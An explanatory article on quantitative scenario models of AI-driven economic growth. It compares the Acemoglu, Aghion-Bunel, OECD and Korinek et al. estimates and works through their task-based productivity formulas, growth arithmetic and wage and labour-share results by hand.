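# Quantitative scenario models of AI-driven economic growth and investment

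## What is a scenario model, and how does it differ from a forecast?

A quantitative scenario model of AI and economic growth is a set of equations and assumed numbers that links progress in AI to the size of the economy, wages, or company spending on data centres. Economists at universities, central banks, investment banks and AI companies have published many of these models since 2023. Some fit on one line, while others simulate the world economy over decades. In each, the modeller writes down the assumptions and uses the equations to calculate the outcome if all of them hold. The model does not estimate how likely the assumptions are to hold.

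A forecast says what will happen, with a stated or implied probability, while a scenario model works out what would happen under a given set of assumptions. For example, a forecaster might say there is a one in five chance that the US economy will grow by 4 per cent a year or more between now and 2035. A scenario modeller might say that if the economy would grow by 2 per cent a year without AI, and if AI makes the 60 per cent of work that is cognitive 3.3 per cent more productive each year, the economy grows by 4 per cent a year. The growth figures to 2035 will be evidence for or against the forecast, but they will bear on the modeller's claim only if its conditions have come true.

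The 2 per cent in the modeller's sentence is a no-AI path, the course the economy would take without further AI. Modellers measure AI's effect against this path. The 60 and the 3.3 are parameters, numbers that the modeller sets from outside the model.

Climate researchers have long distinguished scenarios from forecasts. The IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a glossary from the UN's climate panel, defines a forecast as a projection that has been labelled "most likely". It defines a "future baseline" as a projected world without the factor under study, which is the role of a no-AI path. The IPCC (2007) describes scenarios as alternative images of the future "without ascribed likelihoods". In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a model of the US economy to 2030 published by the Anthropic Institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) likewise write that their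 scenarios "are not predictions" and attach no probabilities to them.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts of AI's effect on growth from economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, forecasters with a strong record and the general public. The median forecast in every group was US growth of 2.5 per cent a year by 2030, compared with the 2.0 per cent typical of medium-run forecasts by government agencies and private firms. The survey also asked for growth forecasts if AI progress was rapid, with systems ahead of people in most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists expected 3.5 per cent in that case and gave rapid progress a 14 per cent chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. A conditional forecast has the if-then form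 of a scenario, but readers cannot inspect the reasoning that led each respondent from the condition to the growth figure.

Readers often take scenario results for forecasts. Ege Erdil and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI built *GATE* (2025), a simulation that calculates how investment responds. In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), Cunningham lists it among the forecasts, with world growth of 30 per cent a year by 2035 under the default settings. Cunningham also quotes Erdil as saying of the US economy over the next ten years, "i don't personally predict 30% mean annual gdp growth". Erdil expects such growth later than the model shows, and he acknowledges that the model may be wrong.

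### Why economists use the method for AI

A draft compilation by the economist Tom Cunningham, dated 6 November 2025, lists fourteen studies in one table under the heading of annual excess growth. The figure is 1.5 per cent for Goldman Sachs (March 2023), 18 per cent for Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (March 2024), 0.07 per cent for Daron Acemoglu of MIT (April 2024), and 30 per cent for *GATE* (March 2025). The highest figure is more than 400 times the lowest.

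Some of that gap exists because the estimates measure different things. Goldman's number refers to output per worker, Acemoglu's refers to a narrower measure of efficiency, and the 18 and the 30 are total growth rates, which include growth that would have happened without AI. But most of the gap comes from different assumptions about how many tasks AI will affect and how soon, and sharing those assumptions would bring the estimates much closer together. Acemoglu assumes AI affects 4.6 per cent of all tasks within ten years, while Korinek and Suh assume it can do every task within twenty.

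Ordinary argument tends to hide this. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* collects remarks by AI insiders. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has spoken of 10 to 15 per cent a year, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas has advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. The piece takes Douglas to mean growth of 100 per cent a year, but his words could also mean two doublings over the decade, which would require only about 15 per cent a year.

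Researchers disagree about why projections of AI's economic effects vary. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, attribute the spread mainly to different expectations about artificial general intelligence (systems that can do almost any intellectual task a person can), which AI researchers expect and most economists do not. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) instead names three disputes, over whether AI's present weaknesses will last, how far institutions slow its use, and whether it can automate innovation. Karger and colleagues had each respondent's forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and the probability the respondent gave to each, so they could separate the sources of disagreement. For long-run outcomes, most of the disagreement came from different views of what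 very capable AI would do to the economy. Less came from different views of how fast AI would advance, which is the explanation they attribute to Cunningham.

When a scenario model's equations are explicit, a critic can change one number and see how much of the gap closes. A 2026 OECD report does this on a small scale, according to Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026). The report gives each of seven high-income economies three productivity figures, for slow, medium and fast adoption of AI, so that readers can see the effect of adoption alone. Korinek gives a more practical reason for using scenarios in the NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*. He thinks the pace of AI is too uncertain to bet on one prediction, and wants governments and companies to test their institutions against several futures and look for plans that work tolerably in all of them.

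### The economic terms

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of everything a country produces for final use in a year. Growth rates normally refer to GDP adjusted for inflation. GDP leaves out much of what people get from AI for free at home.

Total factor productivity is output per unit of labour and capital combined. If a country's workforce and its stock of machines both grow by 1 per cent and output grows by 3 per cent, total factor productivity has risen by about 2 per cent. Labour productivity, which is output per hour or per worker, also rises when workers get more machines, so the same technology has a larger effect on that measure. OECD economists in Cunningham's list estimate that AI adds 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points to annual total factor productivity growth in the United States, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to annual labour productivity growth.

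The labour share is the part of GDP that goes to workers, and the rest goes to the owners of capital. In the United States the labour share is about 60 per cent, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the web page that accompanies the Korinek and Jones paper. Workers' total pay need not fall when their share does. If the share dropped from 60 to 45 per cent while GDP rose by a third, workers as a group would earn as much as before.

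Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres, chips and power supply. Building a data centre adds to GDP in the year of construction, whether or not the centre's revenue over the following years covers its cost.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input or task can replace another. When it is below one, scarce tasks limit total output. Suppose office work and manual work each account for half of the economy and the elasticity between them is 0.5. If machines then supply unlimited office work while the amount of manual work stays the same, total output at most doubles.

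Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 for tasks in general, a number they took from an earlier model that relied on work by the economist Anders Humlum. Humlum estimated his figure, meaning that he derived it statistically, from data on three broad groups of occupations. Korinek and colleagues instead calibrated the parameter, meaning that they set it to match chosen facts or earlier studies without fitting the whole model to data. Humlum's data cover occupations rather than tasks, and published estimates fall both above and below 1. The choice of 0.5 is therefore partly a judged assumption, a number that a modeller picks because it can't be determined from data.

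### Levels and growth rates

Some studies report how much larger the economy will be by a given year and others report growth per year. Compounding links the two. If the economy becomes *M* times as large over *n* years, its yearly growth rate is

*g* = *M*^(1/*n*) − 1.

Doubling in 15 years requires growth of 4.7 per cent a year (2^(1/15) − 1), and growing tenfold in that time requires 16.6 per cent a year.

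| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 15 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| 15% | 5.0 | 8.1 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 |

Output per head in the leading economies has grown by roughly 2 per cent a year since 1900, according to a 2021 report from the funder Open Philanthropy. The report defines "explosive" growth as growth of the world economy above 30 per cent a year.

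Mistakes with growth figures are common, even in careful work. Anthropic writes that growth of 15 per cent a year doubles the economy every 4.5 years, but annual compounding gives just under five. AI Frontiers compares Acemoglu's 0.71 per cent with Korinek's 18 per cent and reports a 25-fold difference. But Acemoglu's figure is a ten-year total and Korinek's is an annual rate, so the yearly difference is about 250-fold.

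A one-off gain is also different from a lasting increase in the growth rate. If AI makes the economy 18 per cent larger over ten years and then has no further effect, it adds 1.7 points to annual growth for those ten years and nothing afterwards. A permanent extra point of annual growth adds less at first, but its total effect overtakes the one-off gain after about 17 years and keeps compounding.

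### Forwards and backwards

A modeller can enter assumptions into a scenario model's equations and calculate the outcome. Visitors to Anthropic's page do this when they enter their views on AI's abilities and adoption, and the model calculates what the economy would look like in 2030. A modeller can also choose an outcome and solve the same equations for the assumptions that would produce it.

In a one-line model that Cunningham quotes, Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek suppose that AI makes cognitive workers 30 per cent more productive and that cognitive work is 60 per cent of the economy. Multiplying the two gives an 18 per cent rise in total output.

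The calculation can also start from an outcome, such as the economy doubling in 15 years. Without AI, growth of 2 per cent a year would expand the economy by 35 per cent in that time, so AI has to raise output 49 per cent above that path. Dividing 49 per cent by cognitive work's 60 per cent share of the economy shows that cognitive workers must become 81 per cent more productive. If their productivity gain is instead held at 30 per cent, cognitive work would have to make up 162 per cent of the economy, which is impossible. Working backward does not yield a single set of required assumptions, because a larger share can offset a smaller gain. But it does rule out some combinations, even when nobody has the data to assign probabilities.

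Larger models can be read the same way. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* finds that in *GATE*, under the default settings, AI would have to take over roughly 50 to 70 per cent of tasks before world growth passed 30 per cent a year.

### What a spreadsheet shows and what it leaves out

The one-line model would fit in three cells of a spreadsheet, and much practical scenario work is done in spreadsheets. Each assumption has its own cell, and every formula is visible. A reader who thinks 60 per cent is too high can type 40 and see how the result changes, without knowing any economics beyond the labels.

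In a spreadsheet, prices and behaviour usually don't respond to changes in the economy. In the one-line model, a tenfold economy in 15 years implies cognitive workers nearly twelve times as productive as today, with cognitive work still worth 60 per cent of the economy. That constant share is hard to believe, because work that had become so plentiful would also become cheap, and with an elasticity below one people would spend a growing part of their income on whatever remained scarce. Cognitive work's share would shrink, and each further productivity gain would raise output by less. Similarly, a row of planned data-centre spending stays the same when chips become more expensive or the first centres earn too little, though the companies would presumably revise their plans.

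A modeller who types in a lower figure for the later years is assuming the response. To derive it, the model needs equations in which price and quantity depend on each other, and a computer has to search for values that satisfy them. Korinek and colleagues let wages and the return on capital respond in this way but leave out saving decisions, while *GATE* also calculates saving and investment. Such a model is harder to read. *GATE*'s investment path comes from an algorithm that solves the problem of an imaginary planner who maximises the value of consumption over time. Someone who doubts the path cannot trace it back cell by cell, so they have to change an input, run the simulation again and compare the results.

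## How does an assumption about tasks become a figure for GDP?

Many published estimates of AI's effect on productivity over the next ten years come from multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on those tasks. If AI affects tasks that make up 10 per cent of all costs and makes them 20 per cent cheaper, total factor productivity rises by about 2 per cent. Economists call such a model task-based because it treats the economy as a collection of tasks that people or machines carry out.

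### Hulten's theorem

Suppose task *i* accounts for a share *s*ᵢ of everything the economy spends on production, and AI lowers the cost of that task by a fraction *c*ᵢ. The economy can then produce the same goods for less. The saving from each task is its share of total cost times the fraction by which it has become cheaper, and adding up the tasks gives

productivity gain ≈ Σ *s*ᵢ*c*ᵢ = *S* × *c*,

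where *S* is the combined cost share of the affected tasks and *c* is the average saving on them. The workers and machines no longer needed for the old output produce something else, so total output rises by about the same percentage.

This is a version of Hulten's theorem, which Charles Hulten published in 1978. The modeller doesn't need to know where the freed workers go or how easily one task replaces another. In an efficient market, an extra hour of work is worth the same in every use, because otherwise someone would profit by moving it, so the total barely depends on where the freed hours go.

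That argument only works for small changes, because the formula holds each task's share of total cost fixed, and that share changes when a task becomes much cheaper. Markets also have to be reasonably efficient. A monopolist restricts output to keep its price high, so an hour of work is worth more inside its business than outside. Total output then depends on whether the freed workers go there. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) adds the condition that AI's effects must come from doing individual tasks more cheaply or productively.

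The approximation can fail badly when AI's effect on costs is large. If the affected tasks make up 60 per cent of costs and AI cuts their cost by 90 per cent, the formula gives a 54 per cent rise in output. An exact calculation gives an economy 2.2 times as large if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is zero (cheap tasks cannot replace expensive ones at all), 2.9 times as large if it is 0.5, and 4 times as large if it is one. The formula omits this elasticity and gives too low a figure in all three cases.

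### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu splits the affected share into two inputs and the average saving into two more. The calculation is easiest to follow with $100 of US GDP.

Tasks worth about $20 of the $100 are exposed to AI, meaning that AI could greatly reduce the time they take. This input comes from a 2023 study of large language models by Eloundou and colleagues.

Firms will find it profitable to use AI in 23 per cent of those tasks, which leaves $4.60. Svanberg and colleagues (2024) estimated this percentage for computer vision, the technology for interpreting images, because its costs are easier to model than those of AI in general.

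Labour accounts for 53.5 per cent of the value of the remaining tasks, or $2.46. The rest pays for buildings, equipment and other capital, and the calculation assumes no saving on these.

AI then saves 27 per cent of the labour cost, or 66 cents. The 27 per cent figure is the average of two experimental results, a 40 per cent gain for professionals who used ChatGPT for writing and a 14 per cent gain for customer service staff who used an AI assistant.

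Total factor productivity is therefore 0.66 per cent higher after ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. The same multiplication with a labour share of 57 per cent gives the 0.71 per cent in Acemoglu's first draft. The changes are small enough for Hulten's theorem to work well. Exact calculations with these inputs give between 0.67 and 0.72 per cent for any elasticity from zero to one.

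Acemoglu considers even this figure too high because the experiments tested tasks that are easy to learn, while many of the remaining tasks depend on context that is harder for an AI system to learn. Allowing for these harder tasks brings the ten-year gain below 0.53 per cent, according to Cunningham's summary.

A productivity gain also raises GDP indirectly, by encouraging investment. When workers and machines produce more, new equipment earns a higher return, and firms invest until the return falls back to normal. In the standard growth model, output per worker eventually rises by the productivity gain divided by the labour share. If the labour share is two-thirds, the gain is multiplied by 1.5, the factor Cunningham lists for Aghion and Bunel. Acemoglu's 0.66 per cent productivity gain would then raise GDP by about 1 per cent, if hours worked stayed the same and the extra investment had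 time to take place.

### The same formula with Aghion and Bunel's inputs

Philippe Aghion of the Collège de France and Simon Bunel of the Banque de France use the same four-part formula in *AI and Growth* (2024), but estimate a gain ten times as large, at 0.68 points a year, or 6.8 per cent over ten years. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, a web page where readers can adjust each input, shows the two calculations side by side. It also puts the Anthropic Institute's richer task model into a similar form, with gains of 0.12 to 2.10 points a year to 2030.

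The table starts from Acemoglu's inputs and replaces them one at a time, from the top down.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Part of the gap | Ten-year gain after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None changed | | | | | 0.66% |
| Exposed tasks, share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 47% | 2.0% |
| Share profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 33% | 4.3% |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 17% | 6.4% |
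| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 3% | 6.8% |

The column for each input's share of the gap uses logarithms of the ratios. Percentage points would be misleading because the inputs multiply one another, so the points each input adds depend on the order in which the inputs are changed. For example, changing exposure triples the ten-year gain whether it is changed first or last, but this adds 1.3 points if it is first and 4.6 if it is last.

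Exposure accounts for nearly half the gap, and most of the difference in exposure comes from how studies define it. Studies that go through occupations task by task find that 18.5 to 20 per cent of work is exposed. Pizzinelli and colleagues (2023) looked at the abilities that jobs require and put the figure at about 60 per cent for the United States. Aghion and Bunel use this share of tasks as a share of GDP, assuming that the two are similar. They also apply a 40 per cent saving to all the exposed tasks that firms automate. That is generous, because the savings come from experiments in writing, coding and customer service, and a broad definition of exposure probably includes tasks where AI helps only a little.

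Aghion and Bunel's case is stronger on profitability. Svanberg's 23 per cent is the share that would be profitable at current costs, so using it for the next ten years assumes that AI gets no cheaper. Svanberg and colleagues also calculated what would happen if costs fell. Aghion and Bunel combine those calculations with an estimate that computing costs have been falling by 22 per cent a year, and get a profitable share of about 50 per cent after ten years. If costs halved every year, the share would be about 80 per cent. These figures are still for computer vision, and computing is only part of what it costs a firm to adopt AI.

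The estimates of labour savings differ because they use different experimental results. Acemoglu left out a trial in which programmers gained 56 per cent, because he considered the programming task too narrow. Aghion and Bunel include it. For customer service staff, whose gain grew after the first month, they use 25 per cent, while Acemoglu's average uses the initial 14 per cent. Their estimate of 40 per cent is the mean of 56, 40 and 25.

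Aghion and Bunel's labour share is higher than Acemoglu's because they took their 57 per cent from his draft, and he later lowered the figure.

Aghion and Bunel get 0.07 percentage points a year when they use the lowest values they consider plausible for all four inputs, and 1.24 when they use the highest. Their baseline is 0.68, and they present the wide range as a sign of how uncertain the inputs are.

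Other institutions have adapted the formula, according to Cunningham's compilation. Economists writing for the European Central Bank used GPT-4 to analyse 16,937 tasks and estimated a gain of about 0.3 percentage points a year for the euro area. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, combines 40 per cent exposure with Acemoglu's 23 per cent and lets the labour saving rise from 25 to 40 per cent over several decades. It estimates that AI will raise US productivity and GDP by 1.5 per cent by 2035. Misch and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund represented regulation as a cut in exposure. They estimated that Europe's gain would shrink by more than 30 per cent if European rules halved exposure in the tasks, occupations and sectors they cover.

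### How the OECD adds industries and adoption

AI can do much more for a bank than for a farm, so a single average for the whole economy hides large differences between industries. In *Miracle or Myth?*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) apply the task formula to each industry separately, using its exposure to AI and an assumed rate of adoption. They then put the results into a model in which industries buy from one another and prices respond.

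Three effects make up the total in this model. Industries that use AI become more productive. Their customers also gain. A manufacturer, for example, pays less for accounting and software. The Baumol effect works against both, because industries with small productivity gains come to make up a larger part of GDP and hold back average productivity growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones describe the same limit when they write that growth may depend on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

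The Baumol effect reduces the gain in output from higher productivity in one kind of work. Suppose productivity in office work doubles in the same economy, split evenly between office and manual work, with an elasticity of 0.5. If each kind of work kept half of all spending, output would rise by 41 per cent. But office work becomes cheaper and its share of spending falls, so output rises by 37 per cent if workers can move into manual jobs and by 33 per cent if they can't.

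Output is higher when people leave the work that has improved most. In the *Supplemental Appendix* to their later paper, Filippucci and colleagues explain that if workers had to stay, the price of what they make would have to fall even further for it to sell. When they can move, the economy gets more of the goods and services that AI hasn't made easier to produce. The appendix also shows that the Baumol effect needs an elasticity below one. If the elasticity is above one, people spend a growing share of their income on the industries that improve fastest, and the total gain is larger than the fixed shares imply.

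This model produced the OECD's range for US total factor productivity gains, 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year. At the time, AI use was 5 to 15 per cent in most countries, according to official statistics and company studies. Filippucci and colleagues conclude that the result depends mainly on how fast AI use rises and how many industries benefit. In their pessimistic cases, demand hardly responds to prices, workers and capital cannot move between industries, and the gains stay in knowledge-intensive services such as finance. If AI is also combined with robots, manual industries share in the gains and the total is larger.

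The same economists and Katharina Laengle then extended the method to the G7 countries, with slow, medium and fast adoption. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) finds that AI adds 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in highly exposed countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom. Gains in several of the others are up to 50 per cent smaller, because those countries have smaller finance and information technology sectors and are expected to adopt AI more slowly. Dividing the range for highly exposed countries by the usual factor of 1.5 gives roughly 0.3 to 0.9 points a year of total factor productivity growth. This agrees with *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), which uses 65 US industries and finds a gain of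 up to 0.9 points a year. It also finds that the Baumol effect stays small if people readily switch their spending between industries or if workers and capital can move freely.

So the extra modelling doesn't bring the OECD estimates down to Acemoglu's level. The OECD authors also assume labour savings close to his. They set the gain on an exposed task at 30 per cent after reviewing seven experiments and similar studies, whose results average 37 per cent, or 31 per cent without the coding studies.

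The 30 per cent figure, like the two earlier estimates, may be too low because some experimenters report time saved and others report extra output, and the two percentages are not equivalent. A worker who needs 40 per cent less time for each task can finish 67 per cent more tasks in an hour. Acemoglu, like Aghion and Bunel, treated a 40 per cent time saving as a 40 per cent productivity gain, which is accurate only for small savings. When every result is converted to extra output, the average without coding rises from 31 to 41 per cent, according to the *Supplemental Appendix*. The experiments also took place between 2020 and 2023, with AI systems far weaker than those of 2026.

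### What the formula leaves out

All these calculations start from a list of tasks that people already do, so they leave out the benefits of any new kinds of work or new goods that AI leads to. They also leave out improvements in quality, unless the modeller counts them as cost savings.

Faster research may be the largest omission. Making existing tasks cheaper gives a one-off gain, which ends once every firm that can profit from AI has adopted it. Aghion and Bunel expect AI to help researchers produce ideas too, which could raise the growth rate permanently, so they say their estimate of 0.68 points may be a lower bound. They don't estimate the research effect, and they note that it could be slow to arrive. For example, an AI system can propose millions of new materials, but someone still has to make and test them.

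The four inputs also do not include the price of AI. The price affects whether a firm adopts AI, through the profitable share, but the modeller then counts the whole labour saving without subtracting what the firm pays for software and computing. The formula also leaves out the data centres that someone must build first, and the output that the country gives up to build them.

Acemoglu thinks the missing benefits are small or uncertain over ten years. He doesn't expect AI-assisted science to do much for output that soon. He also argues that some of the new tasks will have negative social value, such as designing algorithms to manipulate people online. Companies would pay for this work and it would count towards GDP, but people would be worse off. His argument about science is mainly about timing, so it gives little guidance for a scenario that runs for 20 or 30 years. His argument about harmful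 tasks concerns welfare, so a modeller projecting only GDP would still have to include those tasks in the total.

Aghion and Bunel also tried a method that doesn't use tasks. Labour productivity growth in Europe rose from 1.8 to 3.1 per cent a year when electricity spread through industry in the 1920s. In the United States it rose from 1.4 to 2.2 per cent during the computer and internet boom that began in the mid-1990s. If AI has a similar effect, it will add 0.8 to 1.3 points to annual labour productivity growth. These historical figures include the effects of new goods, new jobs and extra investment, which the task formula misses. Multiplying the task-based 0.68 by 1.5 gives about 1 point of labour productivity growth, which falls inside the range. But this is weak support for the task-based estimate, because the range depends on the assumption that AI will matter as much as electricity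 or computers did.

Aghion and Bunel also think growth could be lower than either method implies, because a few large companies already control much of the data and computing power that AI needs and may keep new competitors out. They believe this happened after the digital boom, when US productivity growth fell back.

### Running the formula backwards

Rearranging the formula gives the share of tasks that AI would have to affect:

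affected share = productivity gain ÷ (labour cost saving × labour share).

To raise productivity by 10 per cent over ten years, or just under 1 per cent a year, firms would have to use AI in 69 per cent of all tasks by value, given Acemoglu's 27 per cent saving and 53.5 per cent labour share. That is 15 times the 4.6 per cent he assumes. With Aghion and Bunel's 40 per cent saving and 57 per cent labour share, the required share of tasks is 44 per cent, compared with 30 per cent in their baseline.

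AI can affect only the exposed tasks, so exposure limits the gain. If 20 per cent of tasks are exposed and firms use AI in all of them, it would have to cut their labour cost by 93 per cent to deliver the 10 per cent gain. The approximation is imprecise for savings that large, but AI would still have to remove most of the labour cost under an exact calculation. If 60 per cent of tasks are exposed and firms use AI in all of them, a saving of 29 per cent is enough, and the experiments have already found savings of about that size.

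## What would have to be true of AI for growth of 2, 5 or 15 per cent?

Korinek and colleagues model the US economy up to the start of 2030 by adding investment, research, wages and unemployment to the task formula. They run the model for three scenarios, called modest, substantial and extreme change. In the last twelve months of the run, the economy grows by 2.4, 5.4 and 15.4 per cent, compared with 2 per cent without AI.

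The Anthropic Institute published this model. The institute is part of Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude and has a commercial interest in how much businesses expect from AI. But the equations and inputs are public, and anyone can check the main results with a calculator.

Economic growth depends mainly on how fast AI takes on more work. At the starting point in mid-2026, AI performs about 1.4 per cent of the work that people did before it arrived. In the model, that share rises during 2029 from 3 to 4 per cent in the modest scenario, from 7 to 12 per cent in the substantial one and from 17 to 30 per cent in the extreme one. Growth of 15 per cent therefore requires AI to take over roughly another eighth of the country's work in a single year. If the share stopped rising and AI got no better at the tasks it already did, growth would fall back to about 2 per cent.

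### Tasks, adoption and gains

A task in the model is a type of work, such as reviewing a contract, and each review is an instance of it. A law firm can use AI on some contracts while a lawyer reads the others. Labour or capital, whichever is cheaper, performs each instance, and AI systems count as capital.

Three inputs describe how much AI does and how well:

- The affected mass, *m*, is the fraction of the economy's tasks that AI can help with or do, weighted by what employers paid people for them in 2024. AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work). They employ 62.4 per cent of workers, so *m* cannot exceed 0.624.
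- The adoption share, *d*, is the fraction of instances of those tasks for which people actually use AI. Multiplying *m* by *d* gives the share of all work that AI performs.
- The gain per task, *a*, is a logarithm. A gain of 0.45 means that the same spending produces e^0.45, or 1.57, times as much.

Two more inputs describe what happens to workers. The automation share is the fraction of AI's work that it does outright, and people using AI as a tool do the rest. The last input is the number of new tasks created for people per automated task.

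Korinek and colleagues chose the 2030 values themselves, guided by data on current use. Between 2026 and 2030, *m* and *d* follow S-shaped curves and *a* changes linearly. The scenarios start from the same values of *m* and *d*, so they stay close until about the end of 2027.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Inputs for the start of 2030* | | | |
| Affected mass, *m* | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
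| Adoption share, *d* | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Log gain per task, *a* | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Automation share | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| *Results at the start of 2030* | | | |
| GDP above the no-AI path | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Total factor productivity above the no-AI path | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
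| Capital stock above the no-AI path | 2.3% | 13.8% | 56.3% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, relative to the no-AI path | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

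The growth rates in the table are for the final year, when the curves for the extreme scenario are still steep. GDP in that scenario rises by 40 per cent between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, an average of about 10 per cent a year. The rates are also log changes, which are slightly smaller than ordinary percentages. A log change of 15.4 per cent is ordinary growth of 16.6 per cent, which explains the doubling time of 4.5 years on Anthropic's page. The page also describes growth in the substantial scenario as twice the normal rate, but 5.4 per cent is 2.7 times the normal 2 per cent.

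For comparison, the fastest year of the dot-com boom was 1999, when the US economy grew by 4.7 per cent.

### Checking the productivity gain by hand

The tasks counted in *m* are those that people performed in 2024. Labour accounts for 60 per cent of all costs, so the task formula becomes

productivity gain ≈ 0.6 × *m* × *d* × *a*.

For the modest scenario this is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.30, or 0.7 per cent. The substantial scenario gives 3.2 per cent and the extreme one 14.4 per cent. The full model gives 0.7, 3.1 and 13.4 per cent.

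The formula overshoots in the extreme scenario because, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the tasks that AI makes cheaper become a smaller share of total spending. It undershoots if it uses an ordinary percentage saving instead of a log gain, as in Acemoglu's version. A log gain of 0.80 is a cost saving of 55 per cent, and multiplying that by the 18 per cent of costs affected gives only 9.9 per cent.

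The gains also depend on the labour share. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* puts US workers' share of the economy at a record low of 53 per cent in the second quarter. Using 53 instead of 60 per cent would lower each gain by about an eighth, though the two figures are probably based on different definitions.

The modest scenario, the lowest of the three, is close to Acemoglu's estimate but assumes faster gains. AI performs 4 per cent of tasks, compared with his 4.6, and productivity rises by 0.7 per cent, compared with his 0.66. This takes six years, counting from 2024, while Acemoglu's gain takes ten.

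To produce the gain in the substantial scenario, *m* × *d* × *a* must equal 0.054. If adoption reached only 20 per cent and the gain per task stayed at 0.45, AI would have to affect 60 per cent of all tasks, which is nearly all cognitive work. The extreme scenario requires a product of 0.24. With adoption at 40 per cent and a gain per task of 0.80, AI would have to affect 75 per cent of all tasks, which is more than all cognitive work. At that level of adoption, the gain per task would have to be higher than 0.80, or AI would have to do manual work as well.

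In NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads the Anthropic Institute, predicts that AI will keep improving very quickly but that its adoption across the economy will be slower than people think. Combining the extreme scenario's *m* and *a* with the modest scenario's adoption gives a productivity gain of 4.8 per cent, a third of the extreme figure.

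### Why GDP rises by more than productivity

GDP rises by more than twice as much as productivity in every scenario because the economy also acquires more capital. Firms need chips, buildings and power to run the AI, and they need more equipment of other kinds to produce the higher output.

Without AI, capital earns its owners 11.5 per cent a year, or 6.5 per cent after wear and tear. AI increases demand for capital, which raises this return, and the higher return increases the supply of capital. Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity of capital supply at 3, so a 1 per cent rise in the return, from 11.5 to about 11.6 per cent, makes the capital stock 3 per cent larger. In the extreme scenario the return rises to 13.3 per cent.

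Simple accounting roughly reproduces the GDP results. In the substantial scenario, productivity is 3.1 per cent higher than without AI, and capital is 13.8 per cent higher. Capital earns about 42 per cent of income on average, so the extra capital adds another 5.6 per cent or so to GDP. Higher unemployment lowers GDP by about half a per cent, which leaves it a little over 8 per cent above its no-AI path.

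The usual way to account for extra investment is to divide the productivity gain by the labour share, which would give only about 5 per cent. Automation accounts for the difference. A tool that helps a worker review more contracts gives the economy only the saving, whereas an AI system that reviews them on its own also frees the worker for another job, so the economy has the same number of workers plus the new machines. The automation share isn't in the productivity formula, because a given saving is worth the same either way, but a higher share means more capital and therefore higher GDP.

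Without AI, the capital stock in the model is worth about 3.5 years of GDP, so a stock 56 per cent larger means extra capital worth nearly two years of GDP. Almost all of it has to be built between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, which would take around half of US output over that period, on top of normal investment. The substantial scenario would take about 12 per cent of output.

Korinek and colleagues don't check whether the country could save that much. Their equations leave the split between consumption and investment open, partly because some of the money could come from abroad. They acknowledge that five years of saving at historical rates would imply an elasticity below 3, but they chose 3 because most of the new capital would be computing equipment, which companies can finance on world markets and build in a year or two. That argument is reasonable for the substantial scenario but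 much weaker for the extreme one, where half of US output would be more than $15 trillion a year. GDP in the extreme scenario depends on an investment boom that they assume will happen.

### How workers and owners share the gain

When AI automates a task, all the pay for that task goes to the owners of capital, even if the cost saving is small. The labour share therefore falls by roughly the fraction of work that AI automates, less the fraction added by new tasks for people.

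In the substantial scenario, AI performs 12 per cent of tasks and automates three-quarters of those, or 9 per cent of all tasks. One new task appears for every four automated, which reduces the net loss to 6.75 per cent. Reducing a labour share of 60 per cent by that proportion gives 56.0 per cent, close to the full model's 56.1. In the extreme scenario, the net loss is 27 per cent, and the same calculation gives a labour share of 43.8 per cent. The full model gives 45.2, mainly because spending shifts towards the tasks that people still do, which have become relatively expensive.

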